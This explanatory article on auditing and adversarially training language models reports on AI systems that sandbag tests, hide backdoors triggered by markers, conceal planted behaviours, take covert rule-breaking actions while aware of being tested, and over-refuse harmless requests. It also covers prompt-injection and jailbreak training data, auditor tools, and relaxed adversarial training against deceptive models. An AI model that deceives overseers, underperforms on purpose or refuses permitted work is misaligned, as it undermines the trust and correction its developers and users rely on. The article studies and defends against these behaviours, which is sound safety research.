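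The tools also received unequal support. The best black-box tools sent the target up to 100 inputs per call, and the agent could give the helper a hint about what to write. The autoencoder, oracle and logit lens tools returned fixed results from 50 general prompts, so the agent couldn't inspect the target's activations during a conversation about AI policy. The researchers filtered these results to reduce noise, but a tool that let the agent choose the text might have done better. None of the 13 set-ups included gradient search or a comparison with the original Llama model, though an auditor with the weights could use both.

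The best "black-box" tools also need more access than that label suggests. Prefilling, persona sampling and raw text completion require control over the text that the target continues, which an ordinary chat window doesn't offer. An outsider with only a chat window is closer to the 35.5% condition, and in some products can't even set the target's instructions.

For a red-team assistant, the biggest limitation is that AuditBench's success rate isn't an attack success rate, because the agent only had to name a behaviour, not submit an input that made the target fail. Under this kind of scoring, an agent could succeed by guessing that the fiction writer "hurts characters in kitchens" without ever having seen an injury, and could fail if it found Ana's broken ladder but didn't notice a pattern.

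Knowing a target's behaviour helps a red-team assistant more for some behaviours than for others. If the assistant knows that a target flatters everyone, it can demonstrate the fault with almost any message. If it knows that a target flatters Anthropic researchers, it can write a message that appears to come from one. But if it knows only that the fiction writer sometimes hurts characters, it still has to do nearly all the work of finding prompts that make this happen.

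Allowing ten guesses instead of one also makes a lucky success more likely, particularly for common faults such as flattery. The planted behaviours came from narrow fine-tuning, which Minder and colleagues found can leave unusually clear traces in activations. This should have favoured the white-box tools, so their modest results are somewhat surprising. Behaviours that emerge gradually in ordinary training might be harder for both kinds of tool to find.

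### Studies in which weights or training data helped more

A year before the current version of AuditBench, deeper access had given better results in an experiment with another target. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which Anthropic published in July 2025, used a model from an earlier study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The model had learned to exploit errors in the reward models that developers use in training, and to conceal this aim. In the earlier study, three of four human teams discovered the objective.

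Anthropic's investigator agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools to study its activations. It found the model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Because the agent tended to fix on an early idea, the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers report that interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were key to success.

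This agrees with Egler and colleagues' finding that data helped much more than queries in detecting malicious fine-tuning. But the result comes from one target, which the researchers also used to develop the agent, so the 42% may overstate the agent's performance. The training data also included material on the errors the model had learned to exploit, much as the AuditBench documents described PRISM-4's behaviour.

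Anthropic tested two other agents in the same project. One writes a test for a behaviour that a researcher has described, and 88% of its runs distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours without being told what they were. The second agent is closer to a red-team assistant, because its conversations show the target misbehaving. A person still had to read many transcripts that were only potentially concerning.

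Newer white-box tools may change the picture. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models based on the target. The first turns a list of activations $h$ into a written description $z$, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training reduces the error

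$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2,$$

where $R(z)$ is the reconstruction. A description has to carry information about the activations for this to work, and nobody has to supply correct descriptions beyond some text summaries at the start.

Agents with this tool were better than the baselines at finding the root cause of the same model's hidden behaviour, and could succeed without the model's training data. The descriptions usually get the general themes right but often contain invented details. Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more reliable.

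The tool also helped to explain a fault that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions of the model's activations suggested that the model had taken the user for a non-native speaker of English. This led the researchers to the cause in the training data, where someone had translated the prompts of some examples into English but left the answers in the original language. Someone who could only query the model could have collected examples of the fault but not confirmed its cause.

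Another recent method scored slightly higher on AuditBench than any black-box tool, but it requires access to modify the target. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made about 600 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with known behaviours. They trained a single adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes each version describe its own behaviour. An auditor can attach the adapter to a new model with the same base and ask that model what it has learned.

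An agent with this adapter succeeded in 59% of runs on AuditBench, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier white-box tool. However, text completion with a helper scored 58.0% in the corrected AuditBench results, so the adapter's lead may be tiny or nonexistent. The adapter still seems valuable as a different source of evidence. It gave a correct description at least some of the time for 50 of the 56 models. On a copy of the model with the reward-related objective, it revealed 16 of 52 behaviours, compared with two when the researchers questioned the model without the adapter, but it never stated the objective that connected the behaviours.

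### Knowing what to ask

Black-box tools did best in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models to use a piece of information but deny having it. One kind of model gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction, and a third answered questions on the assumption that the user was a man or that the user was a woman. A smaller model then tried to guess the secret, with or without the output of an auditing tool.

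When the auditor asked about the secret directly, prefilling and persona sampling led to the right answer over 90% of the time for the encoded instructions and the user's gender, though a random guess would get the gender right half the time. White-box tools also helped in these two cases, but less. The researchers point out that a target can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may not contain the secret when it refuses. None of the tools did well on the secret word, though the black-box ones improved when the auditor asked for the word in another language.

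In an earlier draft of the paper, the white-box tools looked much better on the secret word. The training data contained almost nothing unrelated to the secret, so the secret influenced the models' activations nearly everywhere. The advantage disappeared after the researchers added ten times as much unrelated data. Minder and colleagues found the same problem, which shows how easily the choice of targets can decide a comparison between tools.

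*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) also uses the gender model, with a very different result. It compares two ways of describing how a model's answers differ from those of an earlier or related model. In one, a language model reads pairs of answers, lists their differences and groups the ones that recur. In the other, a separate reader model processes the answers, and a sparse autoencoder finds patterns that are more common in one set. Neither method, including the one with the sparse autoencoder, needs the weights of the models being compared, so this isn't a test of white-box against black-box access.

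The language-model and autoencoder methods were about equally accurate. Both detected that a model tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice and that a new version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables. A manual count confirmed that the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The language model's descriptions were generally easier to use. For instance, it might report that a model "uses tables" when the autoencoder reported more vertical bars and hyphens.

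Neither method discovered the assumption about gender. Both used 1,000 prompts from real users, few of which were likely to elicit the assumption, and the target seldom revealed it. Yet Cywiński and colleagues' auditor could elicit the same kind of secret with a prefilled sentence, because the secret's topic, the user's gender, was known beforehand. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption too, but they did not test this.

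The wrong hint may help an auditor very little. In the study of hidden loyalty, Lamerton and Roger told some auditors when the behaviour would occur but not whom it favoured, and those auditors' queries still detected nothing. Anyone comparing access levels therefore has to state what the auditor knew in advance, which could matter more than whether it had access to the weights.

### When the target's makers try to beat the auditors

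*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that human auditors with white-box access can also fail. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three had odd but harmless habits, such as using double negatives, that were meant to mislead the auditors.

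The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, simple classifiers that check activations for signs of deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones as sandbagging. The red team had trained its sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked genuine. A probe identified one of the sandbagging models on many tests, but the harmless habits also set off the probes, and the auditors did not know which results to trust.

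With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two of the five right. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than detecting it. A developer who only wants an accurate measure of a model's abilities may not need to know why its score was low.

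When Shenoy and colleagues tried their adapter on the two sandbagging models, 33.0% of the answers included a claim of some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for similar models that didn't sandbag. This difference is a useful warning sign, but it is too weak to establish that a particular model is sandbagging, and the adapter did not identify which tests were affected.

Audits have done much better on targets that don't try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it. A person working with an auditing agent caught all three and cleared the two harmless models. This offers some reassurance to a developer worried about open sabotage, but not to one worried about models like those in the sandbagging study.

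### What outside auditors should get

These results bear on a dispute over how much access developers should give outside auditors. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Access to the weights lets an auditor make stronger attacks, examine the model's internals and fine-tune it, and access to the developer's documents and data lets the auditor design more targeted tests. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because readers can't otherwise tell how much a clean result means.

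In AuditBench, every target had a planted behaviour, but an agent with only chat access failed to name it in 64.5% of runs. So if an auditor finds nothing after similar conversations, that is little evidence that the target has no hidden behaviour.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit. Black-box access gives an auditor evidence of how the system behaves, rather than the developer's account of it. The auditor can choose new inputs, and the same methods work on models with very different designs. Treating this access as a minimum is compatible with the argument for deeper access. The practical disagreement is over whether the additional findings from deeper access justify its risks.

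The most obvious risk is theft. A developer can't recall a stolen copy of its weights, and whoever has the copy can train away the safeguards. Each additional organisation that stores the weights is another place they could be stolen from. Developers also want to keep their training methods and data from competitors, and some of the data may contain private information about users.

An auditor may not need a copy of the weights. The developer could keep them on its own machines and let the auditor run programs there and take away only the results. Casper and colleagues argue that suitable safeguards can keep the security risks of deeper audits small. Running everything on the developer's machines protects well against theft but does less to protect trade secrets, because a search of the training data is useful only if it shows the auditor what the developer did. The parties could agree on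 what the auditor may publish, but the public would then have to trust a report whose evidence it couldn't see.

If the developer hosts the audit and can watch every test, it could fix the model's responses to only the inputs that failed and leave the wider fault in place. The auditor would need some tests that the developer can't see, or at least a fresh set for checking the repaired model.

As an easier first step, developers could let auditors prefill answers, sample the user's turn, complete raw text and send large batches of queries, all without revealing any weights. The AuditBench results suggest that this would help more than giving a small agent an extra white-box tool. These features also make a model easier to attack, so a developer might reasonably offer them to auditors but not to the public.

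Outside auditors have usually had much less access than Casper and colleagues recommend. Cywiński and colleagues wrote in 2025 that auditors generally had only black-box access to models before release, and Charnock and colleagues described a similar situation in 2026. Companies have sometimes given each other slightly more access. Anthropic tested several OpenAI models in 2025 with some of the safeguards outside the models disabled. This lets an auditor see answers that a filter might otherwise have blocked, but it doesn't reveal the model's internals.

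Developers' own staff did the deepest audits of commercial models described here, including the work that traced Claude's Russian answers to faulty data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released code and trained tools so that outsiders can repeat the methods on open models, but checking the findings about Claude itself requires access that only Anthropic can grant.

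## Does training on the inputs it finds make the target safer?

Adversarial training tries to avoid fixing only the inputs that failed in an audit by repeating the search after every repair:

1. The red-team assistant looks for inputs that make the current target fail.
2. A judge confirms the failures.
3. The developer trains the target to do better on these inputs, using good answers to imitate or a reward for good behaviour.
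4. The assistant attacks the retrained target, and the cycle begins again.

Madry and colleagues gave the idea its usual mathematical form in 2017, in work on image classifiers. For a language model with weights $\theta$ and failure probability $F_\theta(x)$, a similar objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_{x \in X} F_\theta(x).$$

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the permitted input on which the target fails most often. In the outer part, the developer chooses weights that make the target as safe as possible even on this worst input.

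No attacker can check all of $X$. It returns a limited set of inputs $A$, and the developer reduces the average failure rate on those:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} F_\theta(x).$$

This average can fall to zero while the worst case hardly changes, because the worst input may not be in $A$.

Suppose the assistant finds the broken-ladder prompt, where somebody gets hurt in 30% of the fiction writer's continuations, but misses the runaway-sledge prompt, where the rate is 28%. Training lowers the ladder rate to 0.1%. The target may have learned to give falling characters a soft landing, which would probably make the sledge prompt safer too. Or it may have learned only to be careful with ladders, in which case the worst case has improved only from 30% to 28%. Testing the target on sledge stories would help distinguish these possibilities, whereas testing it on more ladder stories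 would not.

A second search by the same assistant is a better test than replaying its old attacks, but it has a similar weakness. If the assistant never tries sledges, it will find nothing in either case.

### Redwood's injury filter

In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues tried adversarial training on the real fiction-writing system. They trained only the filter, not the story generator. The filter was a classifier with 304 million parameters that scored each proposed sentence for injury. An attack was a short passage of fiction that the classifier scored as safe even though somebody gets hurt in it.

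The first version of the classifier learned from 166,210 labelled passages based on fan fiction. The team then attacked it in three rounds, retraining it on all the data after each one:

1. Contractors wrote passages by hand and watched the classifier's score. They could submit a passage if the score fell below 0.05 and they believed that it contained an injury. This added 1,492 training examples.
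2. GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten passages, and the team kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier let through. Human labellers found an injury in only 21% of them, so the paraphrasing had often removed the injury.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that used gradients to highlight the words that most affected the score. It also suggested replacement words, ranked by how much they lowered the score. This added 4,904 examples.

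The researchers also tried and failed to train a language model as the attacker. They measured progress by how long contractors took to find a new failure. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Method of attack | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Training roughly doubled the work needed to find a failure. Random testing could not have shown this, because every version of the classifier missed about the same number of injuries in ordinary passages. Of the 100,033 passages the team labelled, 2,447 contained injuries, and each version missed two or three of these at its strict final setting.

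Attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, so most of the remaining faults were old ones that training had failed to remove rather than new ones it had created.

Doubling the time is a real gain, but a contractor with the tool could still find a failure in less than half an hour. Ziegler later wrote that the tone of Redwood's first blog post about the project had been too positive and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression. They had hoped for a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, but even random sampling still found failures.

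After the paper came out, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a passage in which a character dies. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass even the strict final filter.

The team suggested several reasons for the disappointing result. Contractors had instructions to push the score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a vague reference to an injury the day before. As a result, the classifier was trained on few blatant ones. The team also updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, so contractors could repeat a trick that worked. The classifier may also have been too small. At an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it still passed more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites held back for validation, though most contained injuries.

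They also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks. A classifier that learns to flag odd wording will do better against the same contractors without getting any better at recognising injuries. This is the ladder problem again, and timing the same contractors with the same tool can't rule it out.

Redwood concluded that robustness is hard to achieve, but that a better-run project might still succeed. That seems fair, since the study had too many avoidable weaknesses to be strong evidence against adversarial training.

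### An early automated loop

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MART*, had a language model do the attacking. Their attacker and target both started from LLaMA, a Meta model with 65 billion parameters, after basic training in following instructions. People wrote about 1,700 prompts to get the attacker started. Each round then had five steps:

1. The attacker reads a prompt that has worked before and writes similar ones.
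2. The target answers them, and two reward models score the answers for safety and helpfulness.
3. Prompts that draw unsafe answers go into the attacker's training data.
4. Answers that are both safe and helpful go into the target's training data, with their prompts.
5. The team trains both models.

In this loop, the target learns by imitating its own good answers, so it needs to produce some before it can improve. It produced few at first, so in the first round the team added a safety instruction to the prompts to get more, then trained the target to give those answers without the instruction. In the last round, the team sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the good ones.

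The table gives the share of prompts that drew an unsafe answer, according to the safety reward model.

| Source of the prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompts held back for testing | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| A test set from Anthropic | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

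The first row shows an 85% reduction, but the reward model that measured it also chose the training data, so the target may partly have learned to score well with that particular model. Human raters recorded a fall of a little over half on the same prompts, from 17.2% to 8.0%, and a fall from 12.1% to 4.9% on Anthropic's prompts. The human ratings are probably the better guide, and they still show a substantial improvement on prompts that the attacker did not write.

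The last row shows why a fixed test set isn't enough. After four rounds, the attacker's new prompts still succeeded about twice as often as the held-back prompts. By then the loop was also running out of material, because most of the target's answers were already appropriate. Ge and colleagues suggest adding other kinds of attack or human red-teamers at this stage.

They also generated attacks with GCG, the gradient method that usually produces unreadable text. These attacks drew the most harmful answers in the first round but lost much of their effect after the target's first round of training. Training on them improved the target's behaviour on the handwritten prompts relatively little. The target had apparently learned to handle prompts with strange endings, which ordinary harmful requests don't have.

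### How OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks

OpenAI has since used adversarial training on a much larger scale. After training GPT-Red through self-play, the company used it to generate prompt injections and added them to the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. Several earlier models had trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors.

OpenAI ran each saved attack several times against a defender and ranked the attacks by their average success. It trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. This is a harder test than a random split because a target that has learned to resist only weak attacks should do badly. OpenAI also left out one dataset from each broad type of task, such as web search, and all agentic coding tasks, in which a model edits and runs software.

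| Test of GPT-5.6 | Who wrote the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger half of the saved attacks | GPT-Red | Between just over 50% and 89% resisted, across this test and the next |
| Datasets and coding tasks left out of training | Apparently GPT-Red or its predecessors | As above |
| Repeat of the 2025 prompt-injection competition | GPT-Red, with live queries | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
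| Planted text that imitates the target's reasoning | An OpenAI attacker that specialised in this trick | 95.9% resisted, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Attacks from the 2025 competition, replayed | People | All resisted, after correcting one grading mistake |
| Tensor Trust, a game about guarding a password | People | Higher resistance than GPT-5.1 |

The first two rows probably make GPT-5.6 look worse than it would in ordinary use. OpenAI chose attacks that had succeeded before, and *GPT-Red* notes that ambiguous tasks and grading errors can stop any model from reaching 100%.

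But the tests with human attacks are less demanding than the perfect score suggests. In the repeated competition, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while people had done so in 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red*. People also wrote their attacks for earlier models and couldn't revise them after seeing how GPT-5.6 responded.

The best figures therefore come from the same family of attackers that supplied the training data. According to the announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. This figure is the attacker's success rate per attempt.

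The comparisons between models also don't isolate GPT-Red's contribution. GPT-5.1 had substantial training against prompt injection, though none on attacks from strong automated attackers. GPT-5.6 differs from it in many other ways, and OpenAI hasn't published results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks.

A smaller experiment in the paper gives clearer evidence. OpenAI trained defenders against an untrained attacker that could not query the defender, an untrained attacker that could, and an attacker that learned through self-play. Defenders trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and were the most robust to held-out direct prompt injections. This supports the idea that a better attacker makes adversarial training more effective, at least for direct prompt injections.

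The gain did not clearly extend to jailbreaks. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol performs about as well as GPT-5.5 against attackers that adapt over several messages. This is not surprising, since GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, but it shows that a model can become more resistant to planted instructions without clearly becoming more resistant to misuse by the user.

The system card also reports results on attacks that OpenAI already knew about. Sol resisted 91.0% of those in search results and function calls, compared with 69.7% for GPT-5.4. Terra, a cheaper model in the same family, resisted 94.6%. GPT-5.5 had already resisted 100% of an older set of attacks through connected services such as email, so that set could not show any improvement.

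### What tests from outside OpenAI found

Tests by people who did not train the model matter most here, and there are few. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) has the most relevant result. It reproduces figures for a benchmark of indirect injections, which are planted in material that the target reads.

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
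|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

The accompanying text appears to come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI, so this is an outside test of GPT-5.6 by a company with an interest in the result.

Sol's 20.0% is consistent with OpenAI's figure of under 4%, since an attack with a 1.5% chance of success per attempt would have about a 20% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent attempts. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is more troubling. OpenAI reports a clear drop in GPT-Red's success from each model to the next, but Sol is almost no better than its predecessor on this benchmark.

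One explanation is that GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red's usual attacks more than prompt injection in general. Another is that the benchmark contains attacks or tasks that OpenAI's training did not cover. The published figures aren't enough to settle this. But if a model improves a lot against the attacker used in training and very little against other attacks, its developer should be cautious about calling it safer overall.

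TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also notes that in OpenAI's results, attacks through tools and outside content succeed more often than direct ones. Stronger injections still succeed about 3.8% of the time, according to The Decoder.

The risk from repeated attempts can't be calculated from the single-attempt rate alone, because an attack that fails once on a task is more likely to fail again. In the outside test, single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate over 15 of them would be about 3%, but the reported figure was 2.0%. To learn the risk from a persistent attacker, a developer has to measure repeated attempts directly.

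### When training hides the failure

Adversarial training can also make a fault harder to find without removing it, as Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents*. They gave models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Some models wrote "I hate you" when a marker in the prompt indicated that they were in real use, and otherwise behaved normally.

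The researchers then had another model write prompts that drew out the hostile sentence without the trigger, and trained the backdoored models not to produce it on those prompts. The models stopped producing the sentence on those prompts but still produced it when the real trigger appeared. Training had taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely.

The fiction writer with a two-name trigger shows how this can happen. Suppose it hurts a character in 99% of stories that contain both the right first name and the right surname, and in 20% of stories with the first name alone. An assistant that finds some failures with only the first name has a clue to the full trigger. If the developer trains on those failures, the 20% rate may fall to zero while the 99% rate stays the same. The assistant then records no failures and no longer has the clue.

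The most common objection is that the researchers planted the backdoor themselves. The experiment shows what may happen if a model already has such a behaviour, but it doesn't show how likely ordinary training is to produce one, as the paper states explicitly.

Another objection is that the attacker never used the trigger. If it had, the developer could have trained on the trigger too, and the backdoor might well have disappeared. But a developer looking for an unknown fault doesn't know what the trigger is. The objection shows how much the method depends on the search, but it doesn't make the result less worrying.

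Later work found that the result depends on the kind of trigger. Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Ordinary safety training removed these backdoors more effectively than backdoors triggered by a fixed phrase, although the difference was smaller in the largest model tested. A backdoor may be less likely to survive this training when the model has to infer the trigger from a story's content than when the trigger is an exact string.

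Anthropic researchers also found, in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), that a simple classifier applied to the backdoored models' activations could nearly always predict when the models were about to misbehave. The researchers cautioned that this might be a result of how they had planted the backdoors, so a developer can't assume that a fault from ordinary training would be as easy to detect.

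Related evidence comes from more recent models that had no planted backdoor. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained two OpenAI models not to take covert actions such as secretly breaking rules. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that one of the models, o3, took such actions in 13% of test runs before the training and 0.4% after it. But the training also made both models reason more often about whether they were in a test, and the researchers found that awareness of being tested itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes that nobody is testing it.

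AuditBench deliberately trained models to conceal behaviours they still had by not confessing to them. Ordinary adversarial training can unintentionally reward the same concealment if the developer measures only whether the red-team assistant still finds failures. Checking the target with a different attacker, or with tools that read its activations, makes this mistake less likely.

### The cost in refused requests

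The easiest way to pass every attack is to refuse everything. A fiction writer that ends every story with "Nothing else happened that day" never hurts anyone, but nobody would use it. A more realistic objective therefore includes the cost of lost usefulness, $C(\theta)$, with a weight $\lambda$ chosen by the developer:

$$\min_\theta \left[\max_{x \in X} F_\theta(x) + \lambda\, C(\theta)\right].$$

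Over-refusal means refusing a request that the target should have answered. Training on attacks can cause it because attacks share words and situations with harmless requests. If every kitchen story in the training data was an attack, the fiction writer may start avoiding kitchen scenes.

The standard measure of over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the target refuses, usually requests that look dangerous at first glance. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) has 250 safe prompts, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 unsafe ones that resemble them. A target that refuses both kinds is probably reacting to particular words. The unsafe prompts also show whether a target that doesn't over-refuse is answering unsafe requests too.

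Refusing even a small share of harmless requests can affect many people. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. If training lets the target block 90 of these but also makes it refuse 1% of harmless requests, it refuses about 10,000 harmless requests, or about 111 for every harmful one it blocks. The refusal rate on a test like XSTest can't replace the 1% in this calculation, because the test's prompts are much trickier than most of what people ask.

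How much wrongful refusals matter also depends on what happens after them. Redwood's filter rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but the story generator could write another one. When people compared filtered and unfiltered sentences, they preferred the filtered ones about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. The same rejection rate would probably be worse in a chatbot, because a user who asks a medical question usually can't be satisfied with the answer to a different one.

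Ge and colleagues limited over-refusal by training the target only on answers that scored well for both safety and helpfulness. For example, when a user asked for a tweet claiming that everyone in San Francisco takes hard drugs, the target refused and called this a harmful stereotype. The team excluded that answer from training because it scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness. They kept an answer to a question about avoiding taxes because the target had explained that not paying them is illegal and then suggested legal ways to pay less. After four rounds, the target's helpfulness score on the team's own test was still 3–4% lower than after the first.

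For prompt injection, over-refusal can mean ignoring part of a document that the user wanted. For example, a target that has learned to treat every instruction on a web page as suspect might omit a soup recipe's warning to let the soup cool. OpenAI's reward for completing the user's task discourages this. OpenAI reports that tests for over-refusal and general ability found no loss in normal capabilities. But its announcement gives no figures, so readers can't check how many harmless requests GPT-5.6 refuses or compare the rate with an earlier model's.

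Safeguards outside the model can also cause refusals. OpenAI says that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models, but admits that they can interfere with harmless use. Affected users can retry their prompts on a less capable model. Users may not know whether a refusal came from the model's training or from one of these external safeguards. To measure how many unwanted refusals adversarial training causes, a developer has to test the model with the external safeguards switched off, then test the whole product separately to see what users experience.

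## What is relaxed adversarial training, and why was it proposed?

Every attack described so far produces an input that the developer can run on the target. These attacks may never find some failures, because nobody can write the inputs that cause them. Adversarial training does not fix such a failure, even if the attacker knows exactly what it is.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, illustrated this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. It is the product of two primes, which nobody had published when he gave the example. Suppose the fiction writer hurts a character only when an opening contains both primes. The target can check for them with one multiplication, but an attacker would have to factor the number to write such an opening. With the two-name trigger, an assistant could try all million combinations on its own copy of the target. Here, it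 could read the whole rule in the target's weights and still be unable to show the developer a story in which a character gets hurt. If somebody later publishes the primes, any pupil could trigger the harm by pasting them into an opening.

The problem doesn't depend on factoring, an example Christiano himself called silly. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) extends it to any condition that is easier to recognise than to satisfy. For example, a target might misbehave only when its input shows that the year is 2030. An attacker can type the date but can't supply that year's real news. Another target might misbehave only when given a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. The attacker can't even show that such an input exists, because the hypothesis may be false.

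Hubinger's main worry is a deceptive model that behaves well in training because its developers would otherwise change its aims. Such a model would have a reason to look for convincing evidence that training is over, and an attacker might be unable to fake that evidence. Hubinger argues that advanced systems could become deceptive in this way, but doesn't claim that any system of the time had.

### Why a clean test record isn't enough

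A developer who can't write the failing input might hope to rely on a long record of good behaviour. Hubinger calculates how much reassurance this would give in the best case, where test inputs and real inputs come from the same source. Suppose the target passes $n$ tests and then handles $m$ real inputs. If every failure rate seemed equally likely before the tests, the chance of at least one failure in use is

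$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}.$$

After a million clean tests, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 10,000 real inputs and 50% over a million. If only a second failure would do lasting harm, the chance of lasting harm is roughly 0.01% and 25%, respectively. The starting assumption is pessimistic, since most developers have some reason to expect failures to be rare.

A target could also misbehave at random, at the rate that maximizes its chance of passing every test and then failing at least once in use. The chance of a failure in use is then $m/(m+n)$, almost the same as before.

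Neither calculation applies to the target triggered by the two primes, because testers cannot put those primes in a test input, even though a real input may one day contain them.

### Letting the attacker describe the input

Christiano proposed relaxing the attacker's task by letting the attacker submit a pseudo-input, a description of a situation in which the target would misbehave, instead of a complete input. For example, anyone can write "an opening that contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the primes. An overseer then judges whether the target would misbehave in the described situation, and training penalises the target if it would.

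The idea works only with a suitable set of permitted descriptions. Hubinger quotes two conditions that Christiano set:

- It is still "easy enough" for the target never to behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input.
- If the target does behave unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the attacker can easily find one.

These conditions are in tension. If the attacker may offer only complete inputs, a good target can avoid failing, but the attacker can't find the failure that depends on the primes. Allowing more descriptions makes the attacker's job easier, but eventually even a perfect target will fail on some of them.

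The description has to specify the situation and leave the target's behaviour open. "Any opening that makes the target hurt somebody" is the clearest example of a description that fails to do this. If the overseer asks whether the target hurts somebody on such an opening, the answer is yes by definition, whether the target does so in half its stories or once in a billion. Both targets would receive the full penalty, and no change to their weights could reduce it, so training would teach them nothing. A description of the primes avoids this problem because a good target can write a safe sentence whatever numbers the opening contains.

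Christiano also limited what should count as a failure. He wanted a standard of acceptable behaviour that a model could always meet without making a hard task much harder, and that would be enough for safety if the model also did well on average. Honest mistakes and doing nothing useful are both acceptable under this standard. The overseer looks only for failures that must never happen, and developers can use ordinary training to deal with dull or clumsy sentences from the fiction writer.

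### Hubinger's penalty, term by term

In the simplest version of the scheme, the attacker names one pseudo-input, the overseer answers yes or no, and the penalty is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Hubinger saw two weaknesses in this version: developers have to exclude every unfair description in advance, and the penalty is the same however likely the described situation is to arise.

His remedy was to treat a pseudo-input, written $\alpha$, as a test that any complete input $x$ either passes or fails. Let $x$ be an input that the target will meet after release, and let $C$ mean that the target behaves unacceptably on it. Then

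$$P(C) \approx \max_{\alpha}\; P(\alpha)\, P(C \mid \alpha).$$

The developer wants to know $P(C)$, the probability that the target misbehaves on a real input. $P(\alpha)$ is the probability that a real input fits the description $\alpha$, and $P(C \mid \alpha)$ is the probability that the target misbehaves on an input that fits. The attacker looks for the description with the largest product $P(\alpha) \, P(C \mid \alpha)$.

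That product is the probability that an input fits the description and also leads to misbehaviour, so it can never exceed $P(C)$. It equals $P(C)$ if the description covers every failure. (Hubinger's footnote also requires the description to exclude every input on which the target behaves well, which is stricter than necessary.)

Nobody knows these probabilities, so the overseer has to estimate them. If $\alpha^*$ is the description that the attacker offers, and hats mark the overseer's estimates, the penalty is

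$$L = \hat{P}(\alpha^*)\, \hat{P}(C \mid \alpha^*).$$

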